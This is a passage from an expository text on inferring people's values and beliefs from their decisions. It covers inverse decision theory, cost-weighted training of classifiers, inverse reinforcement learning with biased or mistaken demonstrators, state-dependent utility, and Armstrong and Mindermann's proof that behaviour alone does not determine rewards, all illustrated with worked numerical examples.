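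The correction's accuracy depends on the rule connecting beliefs to offers. With the simple subtraction, the original premium for Indian workers is the 2.72-point advantage employers believed these workers had, minus a distaste of 0.58. Replacing that believed advantage with the true shortfall of 0.56 gives an offer 1.14 cents lower than for Americans. But when employers saw the true figures, they still offered Indian workers 1.07 cents more. The two methods' estimates of what these employers would offer with accurate beliefs differ by more than two cents.

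Asking employers for their beliefs again after giving them the facts would help explain the disagreement. If they still said that Indians scored higher, they had not accepted the figures. If they gave the right averages but kept paying Indians more, the developer would have better evidence of a preference. A useful dataset would therefore record beliefs and decisions before and after employers see the facts, and include a comparison group that never sees them. A sample of decisions might be enough to estimate the average pattern, but it would not show which mistakes each employer makes. Beliefs also differed between groups of employers. American employers expected Indian workers to score 3.25 points higher than Americans, while Indian employers expected a difference of 1.60 points.

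In real decisions, people can also have private information, which the experiment ruled out by controlling everything employers saw. If Judges B and C each put Sutton's risk at 30%, a developer can't tell from their answers that B is relying on a stereotype and C on a threat. The developer would need outcomes, or a record of the threat, to know which estimate to trust. The stated probabilities would still distinguish both judges from Judge A, who would put the risk at 20% and detain Sutton anyway.

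## Recovering how a person weighs one kind of error against another

If a developer knows that Judge A put Sutton's risk at 20% and detained Sutton, the developer can infer that Judge A's threshold for south-side defendants is at most 20%. Another decision at a different known risk could narrow the range. Inverse decision theory applies this reasoning to a record of yes-or-no decisions to recover how the person weighs false alarms against misses. Swartz, Cox and colleagues developed the method in *Inverse decision theory* (2006), with cervical cancer screening in mind. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Laidlaw and Russell worked out when it succeeds and how many decisions it needs.

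### Five patients and one threshold

Their main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor's threshold is H / (B + H), as in the medical model. If we scale H and B so that they add up to 1, the threshold is simply H, which Laidlaw and Russell call c. A needless treatment then costs c, a missed heart attack costs 1 − c, and the doctor should treat a patient whose probability of a heart attack is q when

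q ≥ c

Suppose the doctor sees five patients whose probabilities the analyst knows.

| Probability of a heart attack | Decision | What it implies | Range for c so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Treat | c is at most 60% | 0–60% |
| 10% | Don't treat | c is above 10% | 10–60% |
| 80% | Treat | c is at most 80% | 10–60% |
| 30% | Treat | c is at most 30% | 10–30% |
| 20% | Don't treat | c is above 20% | 20–30% |

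The doctor therefore considers a missed heart attack between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as a needless treatment. The patient at 80% added no information, because a doctor who treats at 60% will also treat at 80%. A sixth patient at 25% would halve the remaining range, whatever the doctor decided.

### Why uncertain cases teach more

Nobody would quarantine a traveller who tested negative for a dangerous disease on a perfectly accurate test. People who care most about freedom of movement and people who care most about public health would make the same decision, so an analyst can't learn either group's values from it. They would disagree about a traveller with some symptoms and no test result. In the doctor's case, decisions about patients at 0% and 100% show only that c is between 0 and 1, which the analyst already knew. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can recover c from such cases, however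 many there are.

Uncertainty makes preferences easier to infer here because the analyst knows the probabilities, so each uncertain case works like a bet at known odds. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning had expected uncertainty to make the inference harder.

To estimate c to within ε, the analyst needs at least one case in the interval of width ε just below c and one in the interval just above it. Let p be the density of cases near the threshold, so that each interval contains at least a share p × ε of all cases. The estimate will be within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of decisions, m, satisfies

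m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p × ε)

If 5% of patients fall within five percentage points below c and another 5% within five points above, 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within five points with 95% confidence. If only 0.5% of patients fall on each side, the number rises to 738. Laidlaw and Russell also show that no other method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

### Doctors who ignore some of the evidence

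The formula assumes that the doctor uses all the recorded facts and correctly judges the probability they imply. Laidlaw and Russell relax this assumption by supposing that the doctor considers only a limited family of rules, such as those based on blood pressure alone, and picks the best one.

Suppose the four kinds of patient below are equally common, and the doctor ignores the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

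| Blood pressure | ECG | Probability from both | Probability from blood pressure alone | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Abnormal | 50% | 30% | Treat |
| Low | Normal | 10% | 30% | Treat |
| Normal | Abnormal | 35% | 20% | Don't treat |
| Normal | Normal | 5% | 20% | Don't treat |

The doctor treats at 10% but not at 35%, which would look like a contradiction to an analyst who assumed that the doctor used both facts. An analyst who knew that the doctor used only blood pressure would use the fourth column and find that c is between 20% and 30%. When the analyst knows the family, the same formula for m applies to these substitute probabilities, provided that raising c never adds a treatment.

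The problem is harder when the analyst doesn't know what the doctor looks at. Suppose a blood test and a scan always agree on whether a patient is above or below normal, and the doctor treats everyone above normal. Of patients exactly at the cut-off on the blood test, 40% are having a heart attack, compared with 60% of those exactly at the cut-off on the scan. A doctor who reads only the blood test and has a c of 40% would then treat the same patients as a doctor who reads only the scan and has a c of 60%. Laidlaw and Russell, who give a mathematical example with these two values, exclude such coincidences with a smoothness condition. The condition requires that a small change in c changes how often the doctor's rule disagrees with rules based on other evidence by only a small proportion, so the disagreement can't jump from none to some.

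| What the analyst assumes about the doctor's beliefs | Decisions needed for an error of at most ε |
|---|---|
| They match the true probabilities given all the recorded facts | Proportional to 1/ε |
| They match the true probabilities given the evidence the doctor uses, and the analyst knows how the doctor uses it | Proportional to 1/ε |
| The same, but the analyst has only a list of possible ways the doctor might use the evidence, and the smoothness condition holds | Roughly proportional to 1/ε² |

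Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many decisions in the first two rows and about four times as many in the last. The number of decisions needed in the last row also grows with the variety of rules the doctor might be using, but it grows slowly with the number of facts on record if the doctor relies on only a few of them.

The theory allows for a doctor who gives some evidence too much weight, as long as the doctor knows how often patients with a given overall impression turn out to be sick. It does not cover a doctor who, like Judge C, knows something that is missing from the record. It is also not enough to assume that the doctor's decisions are nearly the best possible. The analyst needs the cases near the threshold, and if there are few of them, a doctor can get them all wrong with little effect on overall results.

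### A doctor who overestimates every risk

Suppose the doctor who saw the first five patients overestimates every risk by ten percentage points. The doctor declined to treat the patient at 20%, believing the risk was 30%, and treated the patient at 30%, believing it was 40%. The doctor's real c is therefore between 30% and 40%, not between 20% and 30%, and a missed heart attack is only 1.5 to 2.3 times as bad to the doctor as a needless treatment.

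This doctor treats when q + 0.10 ≥ c, so an analyst using the true probabilities will recover a threshold of c − 0.10. More decisions would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong threshold. If c is 35%, the analyst will recover 25%. A model that combined this threshold with accurate probabilities would treat a patient whose risk is 28%, whom the doctor would not treat if they knew the true risk.

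The outcome test used on police searches also infers a threshold from decisions and fails for the same reason when officers' beliefs are wrong. But inverse decision theory avoids the outcome test's problem with averages, so it correctly judges both towns that the outcome test got wrong. In the town where officers applied a single standard, their decisions imply a threshold between 1% and 20% for south-side drivers and between 1% and 60% for north-side drivers, so one threshold could explain both. In the double-standard town, a 15% risk led to a search only on the south side, so no single threshold fits.

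The method needs every driver's risk, including that of drivers whom officers never searched. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating c separately for each group as an alternative to the threshold test, but they assume that the analyst already knows these probabilities. Comparing groups is less sensitive to some errors. If officers overestimate everyone's risk by ten percentage points, both estimated thresholds fall by ten points and the difference between them is still correct. If they overestimate only one group's risk, the difference is wrong.

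An analyst could ask people for their probabilities, but people may not act on the probabilities they report. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, found this problem in small language models. They asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out, then presented the same evidence again with the costs of each error. The models' probabilities shifted when the costs were included, and some of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they gave. Combining the earlier probabilities with the later decisions would therefore produce the wrong c. Further training on the models' original probabilities, and the decisions that followed from them, made the models much more consistent.

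### Applying the trade-off during training or afterwards

A developer who knows c still has to decide where to use it. One option is weighted training, which penalises a model more for missing a disease than for a false alarm. The other is to train the model to give accurate probabilities and apply the threshold afterwards. In 2006 the economists Clive Granger and Mark Machina argued that the cost of a forecast's errors should come from the decision it informs, which seems to favour weighted training. If the model learned perfectly, both options would lead to the same decisions. With a weight of w₁ on cases of disease and w₀ on the rest, a model that puts the probability of disease at q does best to report

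w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

This reaches 50% when q is w₀ / (w₀ + w₁), which equals c if the weights match the costs.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that real models can do worse with weighted training, even when they are scored with the same weights. They trained models to recognise diseases in chest X-rays and objects in photographs, usually giving one category 99 times the weight of any other. They also trained the same models without weights and adjusted the predictions afterwards. For pneumonia, the average weighted loss was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with later adjustment, which is 7% lower. Later adjustment gave a lower average loss in all seven comparisons.

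The effect on the final classifications was smaller. Their value to the user rose by 5.8% for pneumonia but did not change for two of the other diseases. Ignoring the costs altogether was worse than weighted training.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing between what a model learns and how it chooses. With two outcomes and weights of 99 to 1, a model should report 92% when the true probability is 10%, and 99% when it is 50%. These reports are so close that training gives the model little reward for learning to tell such cases apart. A hospital with a treatment threshold of 1% would treat patients at either probability, but one with a threshold of 25% would need to tell them apart.

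Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, asks when unweighted training would be at least as good as weighted training for every user, however they weigh the two kinds of error. In his model, training balances the benefit of finer distinctions against the difficulty of learning them, which depends on factors such as limited data and model size. If weighting reduces the benefit, the model learns less and its probabilities move towards the average. No user who applies the right threshold can gain from these less informative probabilities.

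Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 5% risk of pneumonia and half have a 35% risk. The hospital considers a missed case three times as bad as a needless treatment, so it treats patients whose risk is above 25%. With accurate probabilities, it treats the 35% group. For every 100 patients, that means 2.5 missed cases and 32.5 needless treatments, which together are as bad as 40 needless treatments. If weighted training blurs the groups so that the model can identify only a 17% group and a 23% group, changing the threshold afterwards can't restore the original distinction. At the 25% threshold, the hospital treats nobody and misses 20 cases, which is as bad as 60 needless treatments.

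The theorem applies only if weighting reduces the benefit of finer distinctions across the whole range of probabilities. Gans shows that, with two outcomes and the usual training loss, this happens only if neither weight is above 1. In Autor and colleagues' photograph experiments, the weights averaged 1, so one was above 1 whenever they were unequal, and the theorem therefore doesn't fully explain those experiments. The theorem also assumes that one model's probabilities are more informative than the other's overall. But weighted training might improve distinctions around 1% while blurring those between 10% and 50%. Which model is better would then depend on the user's threshold.

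Weighted training can also be better if people struggle to use probabilities. Gans cites a study in which radiologists often overrode confident AI predictions with less accurate judgements of their own, even though they knew the AI's probabilities were reliable. In his model, weighted training is better when the effort it saves users is worth more than the information it loses. But a hospital could save doctors much of that effort by showing them a recommendation or a few risk categories, without changing how it trains the model.

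Gans applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which builds raters' preferences into a language model by making highly rated answers more likely. This helps if the ratings capture what users want and those preferences don't change. If some users care more about caution and others more about helpfulness, a model trained heavily toward one balance of the two will serve some of them worse than a system that generates many answers and picks the best one for each user. That comparison assumes the system can find the best answer, and generating enough candidates may be too slow or expensive.

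## Inferring goals from people who misunderstand their situation

Inverse decision theory assumes that a doctor's beliefs are accurate, so it infers the wrong values for a doctor who overestimates every risk. Inverse reinforcement learning usually makes the same assumption. If someone walks to a restaurant, finds it closed and eats next door, an algorithm that assumes they knew about the closure will infer that they wanted to eat next door. In two experiments, published in 2016 and 2018, researchers tried to infer people's goals and mistakes from their behaviour.

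### A walk to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated people walking through a small town to a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop or a Donut Store. The walkers can be wrong about which restaurants are open. They can also give in to temptation, which the model represents with hyperbolic discounting. A reward of U that is d steps away feels like

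U / (1 + k × d)

where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days ($3.44 against $3.23). When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

Evans and colleagues call people naive if they don't foresee such changes of mind and sophisticated if they do. Suppose a donut is worth 10 points, a meal at the cafe is worth 18, and k is 1. The Donut Store is three steps away and the cafe is one step past it. At the start, the cafe feels worth 18/5 = 3.6 and the donut 10/4 = 2.5, so a naive walker sets out for the cafe. At the door of the Donut Store, the donut feels worth 10 and the cafe 18/2 = 9, so the walker goes in. A sophisticated walker foresees this and considers a six-step detour to the cafe that avoids the store. The cafe feels worth 18/7 = 2.57 by the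 detour, slightly more than the donut's 2.5, so they take it.

The algorithm works backwards from the path. It considers many possible walkers, each with a particular set of preferences, beliefs about which restaurants are open, level of impatience, type (naive, sophisticated or free of temptation) and amount of random noise. For each one, it calculates the probability of the observed path with the noisily rational formula, then applies Bayes' rule:

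P(walker | path) ∝ P(path | walker) × P(walker)

P(walker) is the prior, the probability of that kind of walker before the algorithm processes the path. Evans and colleagues treated all values within fixed ranges as equally likely. The algorithm therefore infers preferences, beliefs and biases jointly.

### One path with two readings

Suppose the Noodle Shop is on the detour and closed today. Someone takes the detour, passes the Noodle Shop and eats at the cafe. They may have been avoiding the donuts, or they may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The table applies Bayes' rule with invented numbers.

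| Possible walker | Probability before the walk | Chance of taking this path | Probability after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants noodles and thinks the shop is open | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Prefers the cafe and is avoiding donuts | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Prefers the cafe and isn't tempted by donuts | 50% | 2% | 10% |
| Prefers donuts | 30% | 0% | 0% |

An app that recommends restaurants should suggest noodles to the first walker and the cafe to the second. To find out which walker is using it, the app could tell them that the Noodle Shop is closed and see what they do at the next lunch. Suppose a noodle lover who knew about the closure would take the detour only 2% of the time. If the walker takes it again, the probability that they are avoiding donuts rises from 30% to about 87%. Accurate information separates the two walkers, as it did Judge A and Judge B.

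The false belief is the likelier explanation after one walk, partly because avoiding temptation explains the detour only for a narrow range of preferences. If a donut is worth 10 points, a sophisticated walker takes the detour only if the cafe is worth between 17.5 and 20. Below that range they settle for a donut, and above it they can walk past the store without going in. A walker who mistakenly thinks the Noodle Shop is open takes the detour as long as they like noodles enough.

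### Comparing the algorithm with human judges

The walkers were simulated, so Evans and colleagues tested the algorithm by comparing its inferences with those of human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people saw earlier walks suggesting that the walker preferred the cafe, and were told that the walker knew which restaurants were open. They rated temptation as the best explanation both for the walker who ended up with a donut and for the one who took the detour.

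In the second experiment, people didn't know what the walker knew. Thirty-one of them explained the donut walk in their own words and 40 explained the detour. For each walk, the algorithm and the judges ranked the same three explanations as most plausible, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw a walker eat donuts twice and take the detour to the cafe once. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants thought the walker did. A version of the model that left out temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the trip to the cafe as noise.

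The match between 59% and 54% is weaker evidence than it looks. The 54% figure has a margin of error of seven points, so the judges may have been evenly split, and the share of people who choose an answer is not the same as one observer's confidence in it. The algorithm would also score well in this comparison by repeating any mistakes that people make. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

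The algorithm can choose only among the explanations its designers gave it. The judges also rated the explanation that the walker wanted a long walk, but the model has no term for enjoying a walk. It would interpret a detour taken for exercise as an attempt to avoid donuts or find noodles, and data from more lunch trips could make the algorithm more confident in the wrong answer.

When an algorithm infers both beliefs and values from behavior, its errors about one can offset its errors about the other. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that pressed buttons to open two boxes, which sometimes contained food. The animal was wrong about how often food appeared and disappeared. From 5,000 time steps, their algorithm recovered its beliefs and costs fairly well. But it overestimated both the animal's optimism about finding food and its dislike of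 pressing the button, and these errors offset each other. If food is worth 1, an animal that expects food 60% of the time, with a cost of 0.3 per press, gets the same expected benefit as one that expects food 70% of the time, with a cost of 0.4. A second simulated animal with the estimated beliefs and costs behaved much like the first.

### Starting from known goals

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, separate the two problems by solving them one at a time. They consider people who perform badly because they misunderstand what their actions do, such as a driver who skids on an icy road. The method has five steps:

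1. Give the person training tasks whose goals are known, and record what they do in each situation.
2. Propose a set of beliefs about the controls. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the person expects action a in situation s to lead to situation s′.
3. Work out how good each action would look to someone with those beliefs and the known goal.
4. Adjust the beliefs until the recorded actions are as probable as possible.
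5. On a new task, keep the beliefs fixed and infer the goal.

The value of an action in step 3 is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over every situation s′ that might come next. R is the known reward, V(s′) is the value of carrying on from s′, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. The person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), which is the noisily rational formula again. In practice, the algorithm adjusts Q and T at the same time and applies a penalty whenever they violate the equation.

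The first four steps use known values to find beliefs, as in the research on tennis serves. The last step is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that it uses the person's beliefs about the controls instead of the way the controls actually work.

### Why one training task is not enough

Suppose a player in the middle of a grid has to reach the top-right corner and presses the left key. They may think this key moves them up, moves them right, or takes them straight to the corner. The last belief explains the press perfectly, and similar beliefs about every other square would explain the rest of the player's moves. An algorithm that sees only this task can infer such beliefs, which are useless for predicting what the player would do with a different target.

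Now suppose the player also presses the left key in the middle of the grid when the target is the top-left corner. Moving right and jumping to the top-right corner no longer fit, because neither would bring the player any closer. Moving up fits both tasks. Jumping to the middle of the top edge also fits both, but Reddy and colleagues' prior excludes it. Under this prior, the player expects each key to do something that one of the keys really does, and the real keys all move the player by one square.

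Reddy and colleagues tested this on a grid of 49 squares, with simulated players who had the keys mixed up. The algorithm recovered the players' beliefs more accurately with more training tasks. The prior helped when a player confused the keys in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the confusion varied from square to square. In another simulation, the player steered a moving point without realising that it would keep drifting, and thought the keys controlled speed rather than acceleration. The algorithm correctly inferred both mistakes.

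Reddy and colleagues then tried to infer unknown goals on the grid. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that players understood the keys, learned the wrong rewards. When given the recovered beliefs, the same method learned accurate rewards. A rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than theirs. They support this result by citing Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't reveal both how rational people are and what they want.

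### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues tested the algorithm with 12 human players of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each player attempted 45 landings with the algorithm's help and 45 without. The nine possible flag positions provided nine training tasks.

Unassisted players crashed often, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The algorithm compared 100 random versions of the game's physics and found that the players' actions would have made more sense in a slower game. When it helped a player, it predicted where the player's action would have taken the spacecraft in the slower game, then picked the action that would come closest to that result in the actual game.

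With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The spacecraft's average speed fell by 30%, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The study shows that treating players as if they expected a slower game is a good way to help them, but it is weaker evidence that they believed the game was slower. Someone who understood the physics but reacted slowly might play much the same way, and would also benefit from a slower spacecraft. Reddy and colleagues accept that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. The study also didn't test whether the method can recover a real person's reward function. With human players,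 the algorithm inferred only where they wanted the spacecraft to be a moment later, and the tests of reward learning all used simulated players.

A Lunar Lander player clearly wants to land between the flags. In a courtroom, the equivalent of this known goal is a known threshold. An analyst who assumed the wrong threshold for Judge B would also get the judge's beliefs wrong. Evans and colleagues don't need to know the goal, but their answer depends in the same way on their list of biases.

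### Demonstrators who attend to only some things

More recent research deals with people who know the relevant facts but don't attend to all of them. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who plan as if some objects were not there, such as a driver from a warm region who ignores ice. Like Reddy and colleagues, they assume the rewards are known. In simulations built from real traffic scenes, about 12 minutes of driving was enough to infer what a driver tended to ignore.

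They also tried to explain one driver's inattention as a preference by adding a reward for driving on ice. The driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted model crossed one and mostly avoided the other. So inattention can produce behavior that a simple preference doesn't explain. But a more flexible reward could have matched how often the driver took each action in each position. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability always fits observed choices perfectly.

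Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study the harder case in which the rewards are unknown. Someone guides a robot arm to show it how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. They keep the cup upright, but its distance from a laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. In Merker and colleagues' model, the probability of a path is proportional to

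exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ)

where φᵢ measures a feature of the path, such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently they attend to it. Only the product of β and θ affects the path. A person with θ = 4 and β = 0.25 gives the same demonstrations as a person with θ = 1 and β = 1. If β is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about θ.

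Their robot therefore asks the person for new demonstrations. To decide what to ask about, it looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them, and a language model removes those that most people would consider irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person which feature it is unsure about. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives that feature a high β and the others a low one.

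In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021, where 1 is the full range of possible scores. Demonstrations given without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's current behaviour made it worse by 0.016. But most of the benefit came from the special weights, which express the robot's assumption about what people were attending to. Without them, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weights to all three groups, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

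The study also couldn't show whether the robot can recognise indifference, because the researchers had told everyone that all four features mattered, including distance from the laptop. The language model's filter also involves a judgement about values. If it classes a feature as one most people wouldn't care about, the robot never asks about that feature, even when a particular person does care about it.

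The same problem arises when people compare two paths instead of demonstrating one. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has the robot tell people which features to focus on when comparing, and assumes they ignore the rest. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats each comparison as a measurement, made with limited attention, of what the person would think after considering everything relevant. It derives limits on what any method could learn from such comparisons, no matter how many there are.

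### Learning from several imperfect people

An expert's behaviour in one environment may not reveal their goals, even if their beliefs are accurate, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching the expert in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects determines the rewards up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides algorithms for choosing the environments so that the expert has to give fewer demonstrations. The observer could still infer the wrong rewards if the expert misunderstood one of the environments.

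Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result, without requiring anyone to act optimally. They find all the reward functions consistent with each person's limit, and then look for the ones consistent with everyone's limits.

Suppose the best delivery route collects eight parcels in the north of a city and eight in the south. One driver knows only a northern shortcut and collects eight parcels in the north and four in the south. Another knows only a southern shortcut and collects four in the north and eight in the south. Let a northern parcel be worth w and a southern one 1 − w. The first driver's route is then worth 4 × (1 − w) less than the best route, and the second driver's is worth 4 × w less. If the analyst knows that neither difference is more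 than 2.5, w must be between 0.375 and 0.625. The analyst can therefore infer that northern and southern parcels have similar values, even though neither driver found the best route.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on a grid with 20 shortcuts and demonstrators who each knew one of them. They measured error as how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the learned reward, where zero is perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A standard method that fits one reward to all the demonstrations reduced the error only from 0.564 to 0.550.

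They also trained a small language model on answers from five simulated demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. With all five, the model scored a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

This approach doesn't require a theory of why people make mistakes, so it can cover false beliefs, inattention and lack of skill. But someone has to supply limits on how far each person falls short. If the analyst assumed that each delivery driver fell short by at most 1.5, no value of w would fit both drivers, and if the limit were 4, every value would. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the results perform. This requires some independent way to recognise good performance.

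## A proof that behaviour alone does not determine values

Every method so far has needed something besides people's choices to recover their values, such as a list of possible biases, a task with a known goal or a limit on how badly people perform, and no method could avoid this. Decision theorists were the first to find the problem, which arises even for perfectly rational people. AI researchers later showed that it gets much worse when people may be irrational.

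### Betting on an operation

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) uses an example to show how a person's bets could mislead someone trying to learn what he believes. The economist Robert Aumann sketched the example in a letter to the statistician Leonard Savage. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. He is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and she wants to know what he thinks of her chances. Instead of asking him, she has a decision theorist offer him bets on the outcome.

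In the standard theory, a payment that depends on an event is worth the probability of the event multiplied by the utility of the money if the event happens. Suppose Mr Smith's bets show that $100 paid if his wife lives is worth twice as much to him as $100 paid if she dies. At least three husbands with different probabilities and utilities would bet this way.

| Mr Smith | Chance of death | Utility of $100 if she dies | Probability × utility | Utility of $100 if she lives | Probability × utility |
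|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would need money more as a widower | 20% | 10 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Would need money less as a widower | 40% | 5 | 2 | 6.67 | 4 |
| Would need money equally either way | 33% | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

A probability of 0.2 with a utility of 10 gives the same product as a probability of 0.4 with a utility of 5, and only the products affect his bets. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, states the general rule. Let p(s) be the believed probability of a state of the world s, and u(x) the utility of a prize x. For any other probabilities q(s) that are above zero in every state,

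p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s) / q(s) × u(x)]

The term in square brackets is a new utility that depends on the state. Someone with the new probabilities and new utilities would make all the same choices.

Savage's 1954 theory seems to avoid this. He listed axioms for rational choice and proved that anyone who satisfies them acts as if they had one particular set of probabilities. Two of the axioms limit how utility can depend on the state. One requires people to rank prizes in the same order in every state. The other requires that the size of the prize not affect which of two events they would rather bet on.

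If a husband would become more cautious about money after his wife's death, his bets would reveal this by violating the second of these axioms. In Baccelli's version, x dollars are worth x to him if she lives and √x if she dies, and he puts the chance of her death at 50%. With a $100 prize, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10% chance and in which she lives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × √100 = 5). With a $9 prize, he would rather bet on her death (0.5 × √9 = 1.5, against 0.1 × 9 = 0.9).

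But a husband who would value every sum exactly twice as much if he were widowed satisfies both axioms. Savage's theorem gives a single set of probabilities only because it restricts itself to utilities that are the same in every state. The economist Edi Karni, quoted by Baccelli, describes this as a convention that the axioms do not imply. Under this convention, we would infer that all three husbands in the table put the chance of Mrs Smith's death at 33%. If she would accept a risk of at most 25%, and her husband really believed it was 20%, relying on his bets would lead her to refuse an operation that he thought safe enough.

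### Hypothetical questions and open windows

One way to separate probabilities from utilities is to ask people what they would choose if the probabilities were different. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) gives the example of a football fan choosing between watching a game at the stadium and watching it on television. The fan can say what they would do if the forecast gave a 15% chance of rain. Because the question supplies the probability, the analyst can learn something about the utilities from the answer. A consistency axiom then requires the fan's hypothetical and actual preferences to agree within each state, so the analyst can use the same utilities to interpret actual choices.

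Suppose Mr Smith says that if his wife had a 50% risk of death, he would value $100 paid on her death twice as much as $100 paid on her survival. Money must then be worth twice as much to him as a widower. In his actual bets, he values the payment on her death only half as much as the payment on her survival, so he must think her death is a quarter as likely as her survival, which puts his estimate of the risk at 20%.

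*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) relies on preferences under one hypothetical set of probabilities. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) objects that this set is arbitrary, so the method does not guarantee a unique answer. It also elaborates Karni and Schmeidler's earlier approach, which does guarantee one but requires people to compare situations they could hardly ever choose between, such as sitting in the stadium in the rain and watching at home while the sun shines. Karni and Schmeidler admit that such choices are hard to imagine. The answers are also statements rather than actions, so they raise the same doubts as employers' stated beliefs about workers.

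Another solution, which goes back to work by Jacques Drèze in 1961, uses actual choices by people who can influence what happens. Economists call this moral hazard. Someone who has insured their belongings for more than they are worth may leave a window open, for example. Suppose a homeowner puts the chance of a burglary at 20% with this insurance and 10% without it. An analyst who tries to explain the homeowner's choices with different beliefs must multiply every probability of a burglary by some number a and every probability of no burglary by some number b, and adjust the utilities to compensate. In each case, the new probabilities must add up to 1:

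0.2a + 0.8b = 1
0.1a + 0.9b = 1

The first equation alone has many solutions. For instance, a = 2 and b = 0.75 give probabilities of 40% and 60%, the same as for the second Mr Smith. But only a = b = 1 satisfies both equations. Because the homeowner can influence burglaries, only one set of beliefs is possible.

Baccelli proved a general version in 2019. It requires at least as many sufficiently different sets of probabilities as there are states. It also assumes that influencing events does not itself make the person worse off, and that the utility of a prize in a given state does not depend on which option the person chose. The same mathematics can reveal the beliefs of some people who cannot influence events but depart from the standard theory, such as those who consider several sets of probabilities and judge each bet by the least favourable. If someone follows the standard theory and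 cannot influence events, their choices alone do not reveal their beliefs.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

All of these results assume that people combine their probabilities and utilities in some orderly way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, so it contains all of the person's reasoning, mistakes and biases:

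planner(reward) = policy

A policy specifies what the person would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer, or in more situations, can't add anything. They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed policy whatever the reward is.

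They single out three pairs that fit any behaviour. For a judge who releases Nolan and detains Sutton, the pairs would be as follows.

| Planner | Reward | What the judge would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed decisions whatever the reward is | Zero for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each decision the judge makes, 0 for any other | Wants to make exactly these decisions and never errs |
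| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each decision the judge makes, 0 for any other | Hates these decisions and always makes the worst choice |

A computer system that tried to give the judge what the judge wants would act differently under each pair. With the first, it could do anything. With the second, it would copy the judge, including any prejudice or false belief. With the third, it would detain Nolan and release Sutton.

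Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage as regret, the difference between the best achievable result under the true reward and the result the system achieves. They apply a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 about systems that receive corrupted rewards. For any policy π that the system follows,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

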